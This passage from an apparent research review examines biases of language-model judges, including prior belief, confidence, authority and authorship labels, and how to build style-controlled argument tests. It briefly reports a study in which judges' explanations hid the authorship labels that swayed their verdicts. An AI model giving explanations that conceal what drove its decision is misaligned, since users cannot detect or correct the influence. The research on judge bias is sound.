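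### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A study of AI debate seems to point the other way. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first established each model's own position by asking repeatedly and in different words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates, all four models did better arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, it more often rated the argument against that model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

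Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to models.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' beliefs, not the judge's. If GPT-5-chat, the judge, disagreed with the debaters, it may have favoured the side it already believed. That probably isn't the full explanation, because some of the dilemmas were one-sided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, and the models probably agreed about those.

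The two judges also had different tasks. Haiku decided which position was right, so its own opinion was relevant, while GPT-5-chat compared arguments on one defined quality at a time. In repeated trials of the same question, Haiku chose the same position 78% to 86% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to Haiku's prior beliefs, though a position that is easier to defend would also win consistently. If Haiku shared the debaters' beliefs, the debaters could win more often when defending those beliefs, even with slightly worse arguments.

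It's unclear why GPT-5-chat didn't behave like Zahraei and colleagues' judges, which were also told to ignore whether they agreed. It may just be a more capable judge, as GPT-5's results with wrong references suggest. It was also choosing between two full arguments, while many of the largest gaps in their study involved bare assertions. Asking GPT-5-chat for its own answers to the 145 questions would show whether it preferred good arguments for positions it rejects.

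### Why a test needs both true and false conclusions

Suppose a test contains only fallacies with false conclusions, and the judge gives them all low scores. It may have found the bad reasoning or rejected the conclusions without reading the premises. Adding sound arguments for true conclusions doesn't distinguish these explanations, because $S$ and $B$ then rise and fall together, and the experimenter can measure only the sum $\alpha + \gamma$.

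In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when the two conflicted. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures are 99% and 64%. A test using only arguments where logic and belief agree would have made the students look like good logicians, so a useful test has to include sound arguments for conclusions the judge rejects and fallacies for conclusions it accepts.

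Many experiments on style reword a single paper or answer without changing its claims. The judge's opinion of the conclusion is then the same for both versions, so prior belief can't explain why hedging lowered the scores. Prior belief is a more serious rival explanation when a judge chooses between a true claim and a false one written in different styles.

The four speed-limit texts all reach the same conclusion, so they can't be used to measure the prior-belief effect. That would require four more texts concluding that the lower limit did *not* cause the fall in injuries. The sound ones could report that injuries also fell by 30% on the ten streets where the limit stayed the same, and the fallacious ones could report that most residents had opposed the change. On both sides, a judge that follows the evidence should prefer the argument based on the comparison streets, even if it already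 believes that lower limits save lives.

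## The view that trusting confidence and authority is reasonable

Trusting a confident tone or an authority may sometimes be good reasoning. People who know a subject tend to speak about it with more certainty, and experts are right about their own field more often than other people. A judge that can't check every claim in an argument could therefore reach more correct verdicts by giving these cues some weight. Defenders of this view accept that a judge can trust confidence too much, but they object when experimenters count every change of verdict as bias without considering whether the cue was informative.

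### Why the same kind of argument can be strong or weak

The view draws on a theory of argument based on probability. Logic textbooks traditionally list certain forms of argument as fallacies, regardless of their content. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) argues that the strength of these arguments depends on their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is an argument from ignorance, and a bad one. "This drug is safe, because fifty trials found no side effects" has the same form, but people reasonably take medicines on that basis. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) had argued that the textbook examples of this form are weak instances of a legitimate kind of reasoning.

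The theory divides an argument into a claim $h$ and some evidence $e$, and measures the argument's strength by how much the evidence should change someone's belief in the claim. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change, most simply in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds of the claim before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind. As evidence that a drug is safe, "No trial has found side effects" has a ratio of 1 if nobody has run a trial, because the statement would be true either way. After fifty careful trials the ratio is high, because a dangerous drug would probably have caused side effects in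 at least one of them.

Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, applies the same reasoning to appeals to authority. Someone whose authority rests only on power may assert a claim whether or not it is true, which gives a ratio near 1. An expert's opinion on their own subject has a much higher ratio. Evidence also doesn't need a direct connection to the claim. In Hahn's example, shoe size is evidence of how well someone reads because both are linked to age. A confident tone could be evidence in the same way if knowledge makes people both more accurate and more confident.

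*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a fuller model that includes an expert's trustworthiness as well as expertise. The usual critical questions for appeals to expert opinion also cover both. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was when an expert supported it, and their ratings broadly matched the model.

### Combining the source with the evidence

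People often learn about evidence only from someone else's report. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, therefore calculate the probability of the report instead of the evidence itself. If $Rel$ means that the source is reliable, then

$$P(\text{report} \mid h) = P(\text{report} \mid h, Rel)\,P(Rel) + P(\text{report} \mid h, \neg Rel)\,P(\neg Rel)$$

The same calculation for $\neg h$ gives the other term of the likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a source is reliable, and that an unreliable source reports favourable evidence half the time, whether or not the claim is true. The table starts from a 50% belief in the claim.

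| Evidence | Chance that a reliable source reports it if the claim is true / false | Belief after a report from a fully reliable source | Belief after a report from the doubtful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% / 30% | 67% | 60% |
| Strong | 90% / 10% | 90% | 74% |
| Conclusive | 100% / 0% | 100% | 80% |

Doubt about the source lowers belief by 7 points when the evidence is weak and by 20 when it is conclusive. It also means that no report from this source, however impressive, can justify a belief above 80%.

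Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In the first experiment, 97 school students read short dialogues in which one person made a claim and another asked how he knew. In one dialogue, the speaker claimed that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from "excitingnews@wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be. The source affected their ratings more than the amount of evidence did, but both mattered, and fifty experiments reported in *Science* earned especially high ratings.

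In the second experiment, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading an argument for it from either a consumer watchdog or the same spam address. The source made a significant difference when the argument relied on praise from athletes, but not when it cited scientific tests or the drink's bubbles and name.

Hahn and colleagues consider both experiments evidence that source and content multiply. But the second isn't a very severe test, because their theory allows the gap between two sources to grow or shrink as the evidence improves, depending on how close belief already is to its limit. They suggest that future experiments could ask people to estimate likelihood ratios directly, which would allow more exact predictions.

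### What a confident tone is worth

Suppose a speaker sounds confident 70% of the time when right and 40% of the time when wrong. The likelihood ratio of a confident tone is $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$. A listener who began with a belief of 50% should raise it to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.35}{0.55} \approx 64\%$$

If the speaker sounds unsure, the same calculation with 30% and 60% gives 33%. The listener's estimate changes slightly more than it does when the speaker sounds confident, because this speaker sounds unsure less often. Among writers who rarely hedge, a hedge should therefore count for more than a confident tone. This might partly explain why some judges penalize hedging more than they reward bold claims.

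Now suppose someone tells every speaker to sound confident, and they all do so 95% of the time, whether right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener's belief should stay at 50%.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) cites earlier research in which confidence and accuracy often went together, but sometimes only weakly or not at all. A judge that gives confidence a fixed weight will therefore be wrong about some groups of speakers, even if it is right on average.

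### When confidence should stop mattering

Whether an argument is valid does not depend on who states it or how. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, even if the person saying so is nervous and dishonest. For someone who can't follow a proof, a mathematician's word is good evidence that the proof is valid, but it isn't part of the proof. A judge told to take the premises as given can therefore use tone only as a clue to the quality of reasoning it can't fully assess.

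A judge that has checked every step doesn't need the clue. If shoe size is related to reading only through age, someone who knows a child's age learns nothing more from the shoes. In the same way, if $V$ means that the argument is sound, $C$ is the result of a complete check and $T$ is the tone, then

$$P(V \mid C, T) = P(V \mid C)$$

Most checks are incomplete, so tone can still have some value as evidence. Suppose a judge starts with a 50% belief that an argument is sound, and its checks are right 95% of the time. If it finds a flaw, its belief should fall to 5%. If a confident tone is 1.75 times as likely in a sound argument as in an unsound one, it should raise that belief only to about 8%, far too low to change the verdict. With the same starting belief and ratio, tone should reverse the result of a check only if the checks are right less than 64% of the time. This calculation assumes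 that confident wording doesn't itself make flaws harder to find.

Trust in confidence can therefore justify an override by a judge that is bad at finding flaws, but rarely by a good one. It can also justify using tone to break a tie between two different arguments that look equally strong, but not preferring one of two versions of the same argument when the judge sees them together. The plain and eloquent versions of the sound speed-limit argument have the same premises and inference, so whatever their tone suggests about the author's knowledge applies to both. Trust in confidence also can't justify GPT-4o-mini's preference for the more assertive of two correct answers in Datta and Baitalik's tests, because the judge had a reference answer that both matched.

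A cue also becomes less informative when authors benefit from producing it. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. A model is in a similar position if its training rewarded confident answers. Suppose training raises the share of answers that sound confident from 70% to 90% when the model is right and from 40% to 80% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of confidence falls from 1.75 to 1.125, so a confident tone would raise a 50% belief that an answer is right to only 53%. Hedges would be rarer but as informative as before, because the model would still hedge twice as often when wrong as when right. A judge that learned from human writing should therefore give confidence much less weight when it evaluates such models, but it can give hedges the same weight as before.

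### Confidence and track record

People don't trust confidence unconditionally. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied how people react when a confident witness makes a mistake. A witness is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right.

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. A witness who was absolutely sure was more credible than one who admitted uncertainty when neither made an error, but less credible when both were wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left the victim's room. In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until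 they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident one more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney take results like these to mean that people presume confidence is informative until they learn how well calibrated the speaker is. This is close to what the Bayesian account requires, since a confident speaker's error is evidence that the speaker's confidence means little. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that adults take calibration into account, but that children aged 5 and 6 consider confidence and accuracy only separately.

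Sah and colleagues studied how people respond to advice when they can't easily check its accuracy. They had 377 people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from photographs of their head and shoulders, with prizes for accuracy. After each guess, participants received advice from a fictional adviser and could revise their answer. The adviser was either very confident or fairly unsure, and either consistently right or consistently wrong. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never did, and some could give up one of the lottery tickets they were earning to find out. The table shows how far participants moved toward the advice on average, as a share of the distance between their first guess and the advice. A value of 1 means adopting the advice completely.

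| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference was not statistically significant when feedback was free. Participants in that group followed accurate advisers much more closely than inaccurate ones and gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect, while accuracy had no effect.

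The results from the group that had to pay for feedback are the most worrying for this view. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confidence made people less likely to get the information they needed to judge whether to trust it. Some of this may be sensible, since someone who already believes an adviser has less reason to pay for a check, but it also makes people less likely to discover when a confident adviser is wrong.

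A model judge usually has no record of how accurate the author has been in the past. It is therefore in much the same position as the participants without feedback, and has to rely on what it learned in training about confident writers in general.

### Whether models weigh evidence as the theory requires

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested whether two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, followed Bayesian rules. The models answered questions and stated their confidence, with and without a passage of evidence. Under those rules, good evidence should raise confidence, evidence for a wrong answer should lower it, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged.

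On science questions, good evidence raised GPT-4o's average confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. Conflicting evidence lowered its confidence to 87.5%, and irrelevant text lowered it to 86.1%. Text from a different field had less effect than text about another question in the same field, so the models may have mistaken loosely related passages for relevant ones. When the evidence was a guess or vague memory that happened to be right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 88%, but its stated confidence didn't rise.

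Kim and colleagues also varied the reliability of the evidence while keeping the correct answer in it. Both models stated more confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post or an individual. They also stated more confidence in recent findings than in old ones, and in controlled experiments than in a witness's observation. These changes are all in the right direction. However, the models gave fewer correct answers with the reputable source than with the anonymous one, even though the correct answer was in the evidence both times, so their added confidence was unjustified. The effect on confidence also disappeared when the researchers measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer instead of asking it for a number.

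These models were answering questions themselves. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Baghshah (2025) instead tested models as judges, using 100 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text's origin, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels and measured how often the judge chose the first text each time. The table gives the difference in percentage points, which is positive when the judge preferred the first of the two labels.

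| Labels compared | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 / 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert / unknown source | +18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human / unknown source | +7 | +3 | +14 | +6 |
| Human / language model | +4 | +6 | +16 | +22 |
| Language model / unknown source | +4 | +5 | +4 | +5 |

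Each test used only 100 pairs, so the smallest differences may be noise. The figures are also net changes, so some verdicts could have shifted in the opposite direction.

Marioriyad and colleagues argue that a faithful judge should ignore who wrote a text and when. But on the Bayesian account, a judge that doesn't know the facts has reason to consider both when it assesses a factual answer, because an expert is more likely to be right and an answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date. The date also mattered more for factual answers than for stories, as one would expect if the judges were using it to infer accuracy.

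Relying on the label is harder to defend for stories. The judge can read the whole story, and its quality doesn't depend on facts only the author could know. A judge that had assessed the story properly would learn little from the label, yet labeling one story human-written and the other machine-written shifted the verdicts by 16 and 22 points.

The labels never appeared in either judge's explanations, which always cited qualities such as clarity or completeness. Even if it was reasonable to use the labels, a user reading the explanations could not tell that the verdict depended partly on who supposedly wrote the text, and so could not correct for a false label.

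*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a label saying who wrote a comment should not matter. In the study, 505 people in the United States rated the logical accuracy of comments on news articles on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Each person saw comments under only one of five conditions: labeled as written by a human, by AI, by a human with AI assistance, or by AI with human assistance, or not labeled. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under every condition.

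| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The label made little difference to people's ratings of sound comments, but a human label raised their ratings of fallacies by almost a point. Participants who saw either of the two labels that drew higher ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully.

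None of the differences between labels was significant for the models. All three rated fallacious comments below sound ones, by 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude. The Bayesian account requires this result, because anyone can check the reasoning in a short comment without knowing its author. But a model that ignored every label, including useful ones, would have produced the same result. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that their labels carried no useful information and suggest testing labels that do. At least one recent model, GPT-6 Sol, used relevant information about sources in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

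The two studies of labels don't necessarily conflict. Marioriyad and colleagues used an older OpenAI model and made the judges choose between texts, which magnifies small preferences. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both studies, and labels affected its judgments when it chose between texts by overall quality but not when it rated the logic of a single comment.

### A test that separates inference from bias

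In most experiments on style, the experimenter decides which texts sound confident, so confidence is not evidence of quality. The judge usually isn't told this and may be applying a rule that works well outside the experiment. Its verdicts would look the same as those of a judge that simply favors confident prose.

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. In a classic task, an experimenter draws coloured chips from a bag, and participants estimate which of several mixtures the bag contains. They usually change their estimates less than they should under Bayes' theorem. Hahn and colleagues suggest that some of this apparent error is reasonable distrust of the experimenter, who has often fixed the supposedly random draws in advance.

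To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could vary how well confident wording predicts soundness and see whether the judge's reliance on it changes too. The judge would first see a large set of labeled arguments, half sound and half fallacious. In one version of the set, 70% of the sound arguments and 40% of the fallacious ones sound confident. In another, 55% of each do. In a third, 40% of the sound arguments and 70% of the fallacious ones do. Confident wording is equally common in all three versions, and only its relationship to soundness differs. The judge would then score new arguments one at a time, some worded confidently and some hedged.

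A judge that treats confidence as evidence should reward it after the first set, ignore it after the second and penalize it after the third. A judge that simply prefers confident prose would reward it equally after all three. A partial change would be harder to interpret, because a judge that has long found confidence informative shouldn't stop relying on it after a few examples. Stating the percentages outright would remove that reason for a partial change. The experimenter should also ask the judge what the percentages imply, to check whether a judge that doesn't use them has understood them. The new arguments should include fallacies that the judge already identifies when they are plainly worded, because confidence should have almost no effect on those after any of the three sets.

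## Whether style can be changed without changing the argument

An experiment on style needs arguments that differ in wording but not in reasoning. Ordinary writing rarely supplies them, because people who reason carefully often write well too. If a judge gives confident essays higher marks, it may be rewarding the confidence, or the confident essays may contain better arguments. Collecting more essays doesn't help, since both explanations predict the same marks. Research papers pose the same problem, because bold language in a paper can come from strong results as well as from hype (Qiu, Chen and Li, 2025, *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*).

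One response is statistical. Arena runs a leaderboard on which people vote between two chatbots' answers. Its article *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* describes adding style features to the regression behind the ranking. In simplified form, with length as the only feature,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

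Here $\beta$ is a chatbot's strength, $L$ is the length of its answer, $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to length, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because the difference in length is divided by the total length, a 20-token difference (tokens are words or parts of words) gives $z = 0.02$ for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which count as nearly equal in length, but $z = 0.33$ for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

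A regression like this can adjust only for measured features. It can also overcorrect when an answer is longer because it contains more evidence. Experimenters can avoid both problems by creating their own texts.

### Separating the effects of soundness and style

Suppose a judge gives the four speed-limit texts these scores out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| | Plain | Eloquent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
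| **Sound** | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| **Fallacious** | 50 | 66 | 58 |
| **Average** | 60 | 72 | |

The effect of soundness is $74 - 58 = 16$ points, and the effect of style is $72 - 60 = 12$. The interaction is the difference between what eloquence adds to the sound argument and what it adds to the fallacious one:

$$(78 - 70) - (66 - 50) = -8$$

We would expect a negative interaction if eloquence hid the flaw. But it can also arise because a scale has a maximum score, which leaves good texts less room to gain.

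In this example, style decides both comparisons between equally sound arguments, and the eloquent text wins each time. Style does not override soundness, because the plain sound argument scores 70 and the eloquent fallacy scores 66.

Estimating how often overrides happen requires many topics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two judges score a set of four texts on each of ten topics. For both judges, eloquence always adds 10 points. Judge A scores the sound argument 20 points above the fallacious one on every topic. Judge B scores it 35 points higher on the five topics where the fallacy is crude and 5 points higher on the five where it is subtle.

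| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of soundness | 20 | 20 |
| Effect of style | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 |
| Ties that go to the eloquent text | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Overrides | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The averages are identical, but eloquence makes Judge B prefer the worse argument on half the topics. An experimenter therefore has to count these overrides topic by topic, including only topics where the judge prefers the sound argument when both are written plainly.

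For real judges too, sensitivity to style is a poor guide to how often the worse text wins. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write variants that changed the style, the substance or both. Their style bias index simplifies to the average absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and for a neutral paraphrase of it. The table covers four judges that saw no background literature, and its last two columns count ties as failures.

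| Judge | Style bias index | Stronger idea scored higher | Strong plain idea beat weak persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

Style moved Qwen3.5-4B's scores more than twice as much as Qwen3.5-27B's, yet the smaller model chose the stronger idea far more often. The larger model seems mainly to have had trouble recognizing substance. None of the four models did noticeably worse when the weak idea had the persuasive wording, so these figures are not strong evidence that style overrides substance, despite the paper's title. They don't rule that out either, because the last two columns use different pairs of ideas. The index also ignores the direction of a change, so random variation in a judge's scores would raise it even if style had no effect.

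### How the argument can change by accident

The calculations above assume that the two styles express the same argument. The words "beyond all doubt" in the eloquent speed-limit texts break that assumption. The easiest remedy is to keep the concluding sentence the same in all four texts and vary only the style of the premises. That won't work for a study of confidence or hedging, where the strength of the claim is hard to separate from the style. Such a study can show each reader one version and ask them to write down what it claims and how firmly. If the answers differ between versions, the experiment has changed the claim as well as the style.

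A rewriter can also repair or damage the inference. A model asked to make the speed-limit fallacy more persuasive might add that injuries did not fall on other streets. This would make the argument more persuasive by supplying the missing evidence. Comparing lists of each version's premises and conclusion can catch such changes. A neutral paraphrase by the same model is a useful control, because any damage caused by rewriting in general should affect it too.

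Eloquence usually adds words, and a judge may be responding to the extra length rather than the style. Keeping the texts equally long avoids this problem but can force the writer to drop information. The four speed-limit texts are equally long, but the plain ones state that injuries were 30% lower "than in the year before", while the eloquent ones omit that phrase to make room for more colourful language. Another solution is to let the eloquent text be longer and add a plain version with neutral padding. If the padded text gains as much over the original plain text as the eloquent one does, length is enough to explain the gain.

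Finally, a judge may misread unnatural wording. Datta and Baitalik found a penalty for hedging in their pilot, but it disappeared after they repaired their test sentences. The low-confidence papers in the peer-review experiment also contained unusually many hedges. Native speakers can rate how natural each version sounds. The experimenter can also have the judge restate the argument before scoring it, at least for a sample, to check whether it understood.

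People need to check that the rewrites are faithful, because even competent rewriters make mistakes. Ji and colleagues had two annotators check 40 pairs of each main type. The annotators found that the scientific substance was unchanged in 97.5% of neutral paraphrases, 92.5% of overconfident versions, and 87.5% of versions that combined grand vision, novelty and practical value. The differences amount to only a few pairs, but they suggest that heavier restyling is more likely to change the content.

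Accidental changes to the argument matter more when the style effect is small. In the invented example, sound arguments score 16 points higher than fallacious ones on average. If one rewrite in eight accidentally turned a fallacy into a sound argument, the average score of the rewritten fallacies would rise by about 2 points even if style had no effect. Such changes could therefore explain a measured style effect of 2 points, but not one of 12.

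### Why similarity scores are a weak check

Human checking is slow, so researchers often score the similarity of two texts automatically. A common method converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether such scores detect a change of meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction left the similarity at 0.96. A working system with a cut-off of 0.60 approved all 56 altered instructions in the test and all 15 faithful rewrites.

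Reversing a sentence's meaning may take one word, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's texts, natural reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, where 1 means the same set of words, and full restatements had about 0.06. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the changes the system detected worst, which is a problem for experiments on hedging. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness. Two long sentences that differed only in "may" and "may very well" had a similarity of 0.96. When one of them was negative, the similarity was 0.98.

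Frias separated wording from meaning by building text pairs with every combination of same or opposite meaning and high or low word overlap. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, nine ways of computing embeddings scored at least 0.975 for detecting overlap but only 0.44 to 0.815 for detecting meaning. Each of the two tasks had only ten pairs per combination. The best embeddings did somewhat better at distinguishing a reversal of meaning from a paraphrase with equal word overlap.

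Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, explain why these scores can look reliable. On existing collections of rewrites, cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings of whether they kept the content, close to the 0.64 for Llama 3 70B prompted to rate the rewrites. They then built a harder set of 500 rewrites. For each source sentence, one version changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error. On this set, the correlation for cosine similarity fell to 0.01, while Llama's was 0.82. BLEU, which scores matching sequences of words, had a correlation of −0.17, so it tended to give higher scores to the rewrites with errors.

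Similarity scores can still measure how much the wording changed, but a high score is not evidence that the argument survived. An experimenter can use the scores to check that the sound and fallacious arguments were restyled equally heavily. Otherwise, the interaction between style and soundness could reflect a difference in eloquence.

### Four ways to build the texts

Editing a few words gives the experimenter the most control. It suits hedges and short expressions of confidence, which can go in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. But even a small edit can remove a word that an argument needs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for removing words that text classifiers use as shortcuts. In one example, two sentences about temples in Nepal still contradict each other after editing, as intended, but the edit deleted "all" from a statement that all temples of a certain type are Hindu. The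 contradiction did not depend on that word, though an argument that a particular temple of that type must be Hindu would.

Small edits can also turn a sound argument into a fallacious one, but models often fail at such edits. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to make minimal edits to clinical questions that would change the correct answer, and only 228 of 900 attempts worked. Of the 672 failures, 385 left the answer unchanged and 175 changed the case too much. If the same is true of arguments, many of a model's supposed fallacies would still be sound, and others would differ from the original in several ways at once. Researchers could instead match each fallacy with a valid argument that uses the same scheme, or common pattern of inference.

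Rewriting the whole text produces more natural prose and allows a larger change of style, as in the research ideas and the peer-review experiment. It can also show that style is not the cause of a judge's errors. *RealMath-Eval* reports a test on 72 student solutions that a model judge had mismarked by at least two points. After the solutions were rewritten into a standard format, in a way meant to preserve their logic, 64 of the marks were still wrong by at least two points and only two were exactly right. Even this small improvement may not be due to style, because marks chosen for being very wrong would probably improve a little if the judge marked the same solutions again.

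Style fusion writes two different answers in the same style. *Fairness or Fluency?* uses it to measure how predictable a judge finds right and wrong answers, without penalizing them for unfamiliar phrasing. The judge first answers the question in its own words. GPT-4.1 then writes two versions of that reply, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and everything else is meant to stay identical. This equalizes the style well, but parts of the original reply can carry over. In one example, the judge's reply ended with "regardless of its consequences", and GPT-4.1 kept those words in both versions. In the wrong version, an action was therefore permissible both "only because of its effects" and "regardless of its consequences", a contradiction that makes the answer easier to reject. The researchers had too many of these texts to check by hand.

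The same paper contains a factorial experiment that didn't need a model to rewrite the text, because professional translators had already put the questions and answers into 14 languages. Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. The researchers measured the preference for English as a judge's accuracy when the right answer was in English minus its accuracy when the wrong answer was. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English, although the prompt told them not to consider language. Predictability explained only part of this preference. The correlation between how surprising a text was and how much the judge favoured it was modest, at around −0.3 to −0.4, and a language effect remained after the researchers controlled for predictability.

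The fourth method is to write several versions from the same content, so that no version is the original. Qiu and colleagues used it to measure the rhetoric of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. One model extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper, and another used that material to write 30 abstracts in the style of different personas, such as a sleep-deprived PhD student or a famous researcher. For calibration, these abstracts stayed within 15 words of the real abstract's length. GPT-4o then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30, and the Bradley–Terry model converted its choices into a rhetorical score. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human raters on 88.4% of a sample of comparisons.

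The rhetorical scores had almost no correlation with peer reviewers' ratings (−0.015), but among papers with similar ratings, subfields and years, a one-unit higher score was associated with about 25 more citations. Rhetoric may not be the cause, since well-known authors might both write more boldly and attract more readers. Rhetorical scores also rose sharply after 2023. Among papers from 2024 and 2025, the estimated share of model-written text was more than twice as high in the most rhetorical tenth as in the least rhetorical tenth.

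This method is better for measuring hype than for testing judges. Qiu and colleagues define a stronger style as one that broadens a paper's implications and emphasizes its novelty and impact. An abstract that says a method works more widely makes a different claim, even if the experiments are the same. Qiu and colleagues also found it much harder to get models to write with little rhetoric than with much, and two thirds of the personas wrote more rhetorically than the human authors. Researchers who have a model write the plain version of an argument should therefore check that it is plain.

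### Whether models can check the texts

If people are too slow and similarity scores too crude, a model could check each pair instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this for grammar in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. In each of their minimal pairs, one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half the judges chose the intended sentence, so a good validator should flag those pairs.

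When three recent models chose the more natural sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. High agreement means little here because bad pairs are so rare that a model approving every pair would agree with people about 95% of the time. Having the models rate each sentence separately caught more of the bad pairs but also flagged many more good ones.

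Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on the English pairs and a larger set in Quebec French. Among the pairs that people accepted, those that the main validator flagged were 18.9 points harder for these models than the rest, so deleting them would make the models look better than they are. When they repeated the test in Dutch, the gap was 13.4 points.

These results concern grammar and may not carry over to arguments. Native speakers more or less define what is acceptable in their language, but a majority vote does not decide whether an inference is good, and a capable model may be better than an untrained person at spotting a fallacy. Still, a similar problem could arise with arguments, and it could be worse. Suppose eloquent wording makes a model overlook a flaw, and an experimenter uses that model to check that the plain and eloquent versions of a fallacy are equally unsound. The model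 will rate the eloquent version as better reasoned. If the experimenter discards such pairs as bad rewrites, the test loses the cases in which eloquence has the most effect.

Asking whether two versions contain the same premises and conclusion is safer than asking whether they are equally sound. Llama's good results on planted errors suggest that models can do this for short sentences, but those errors, such as replacing a president with a first lady, are easier to notice than a missing comparison group. An experimenter can test a validator on arguments by mixing in pairs with known faults and counting how many it catches. The pairs it flags should go to people instead of being deleted, as Tang and Qu recommend, and so should a random sample of the pairs it approves.

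## Whether persuasive wording hides fallacies from models

A fallacy looks like a better argument than it is, even in plain wording. Walton (2010) argues in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* that many fallacies copy the form of a good argument but fail at a step that a quick reader skips. Several recent tests of models rely on this account.

### How a fallacy borrows a good argument's form

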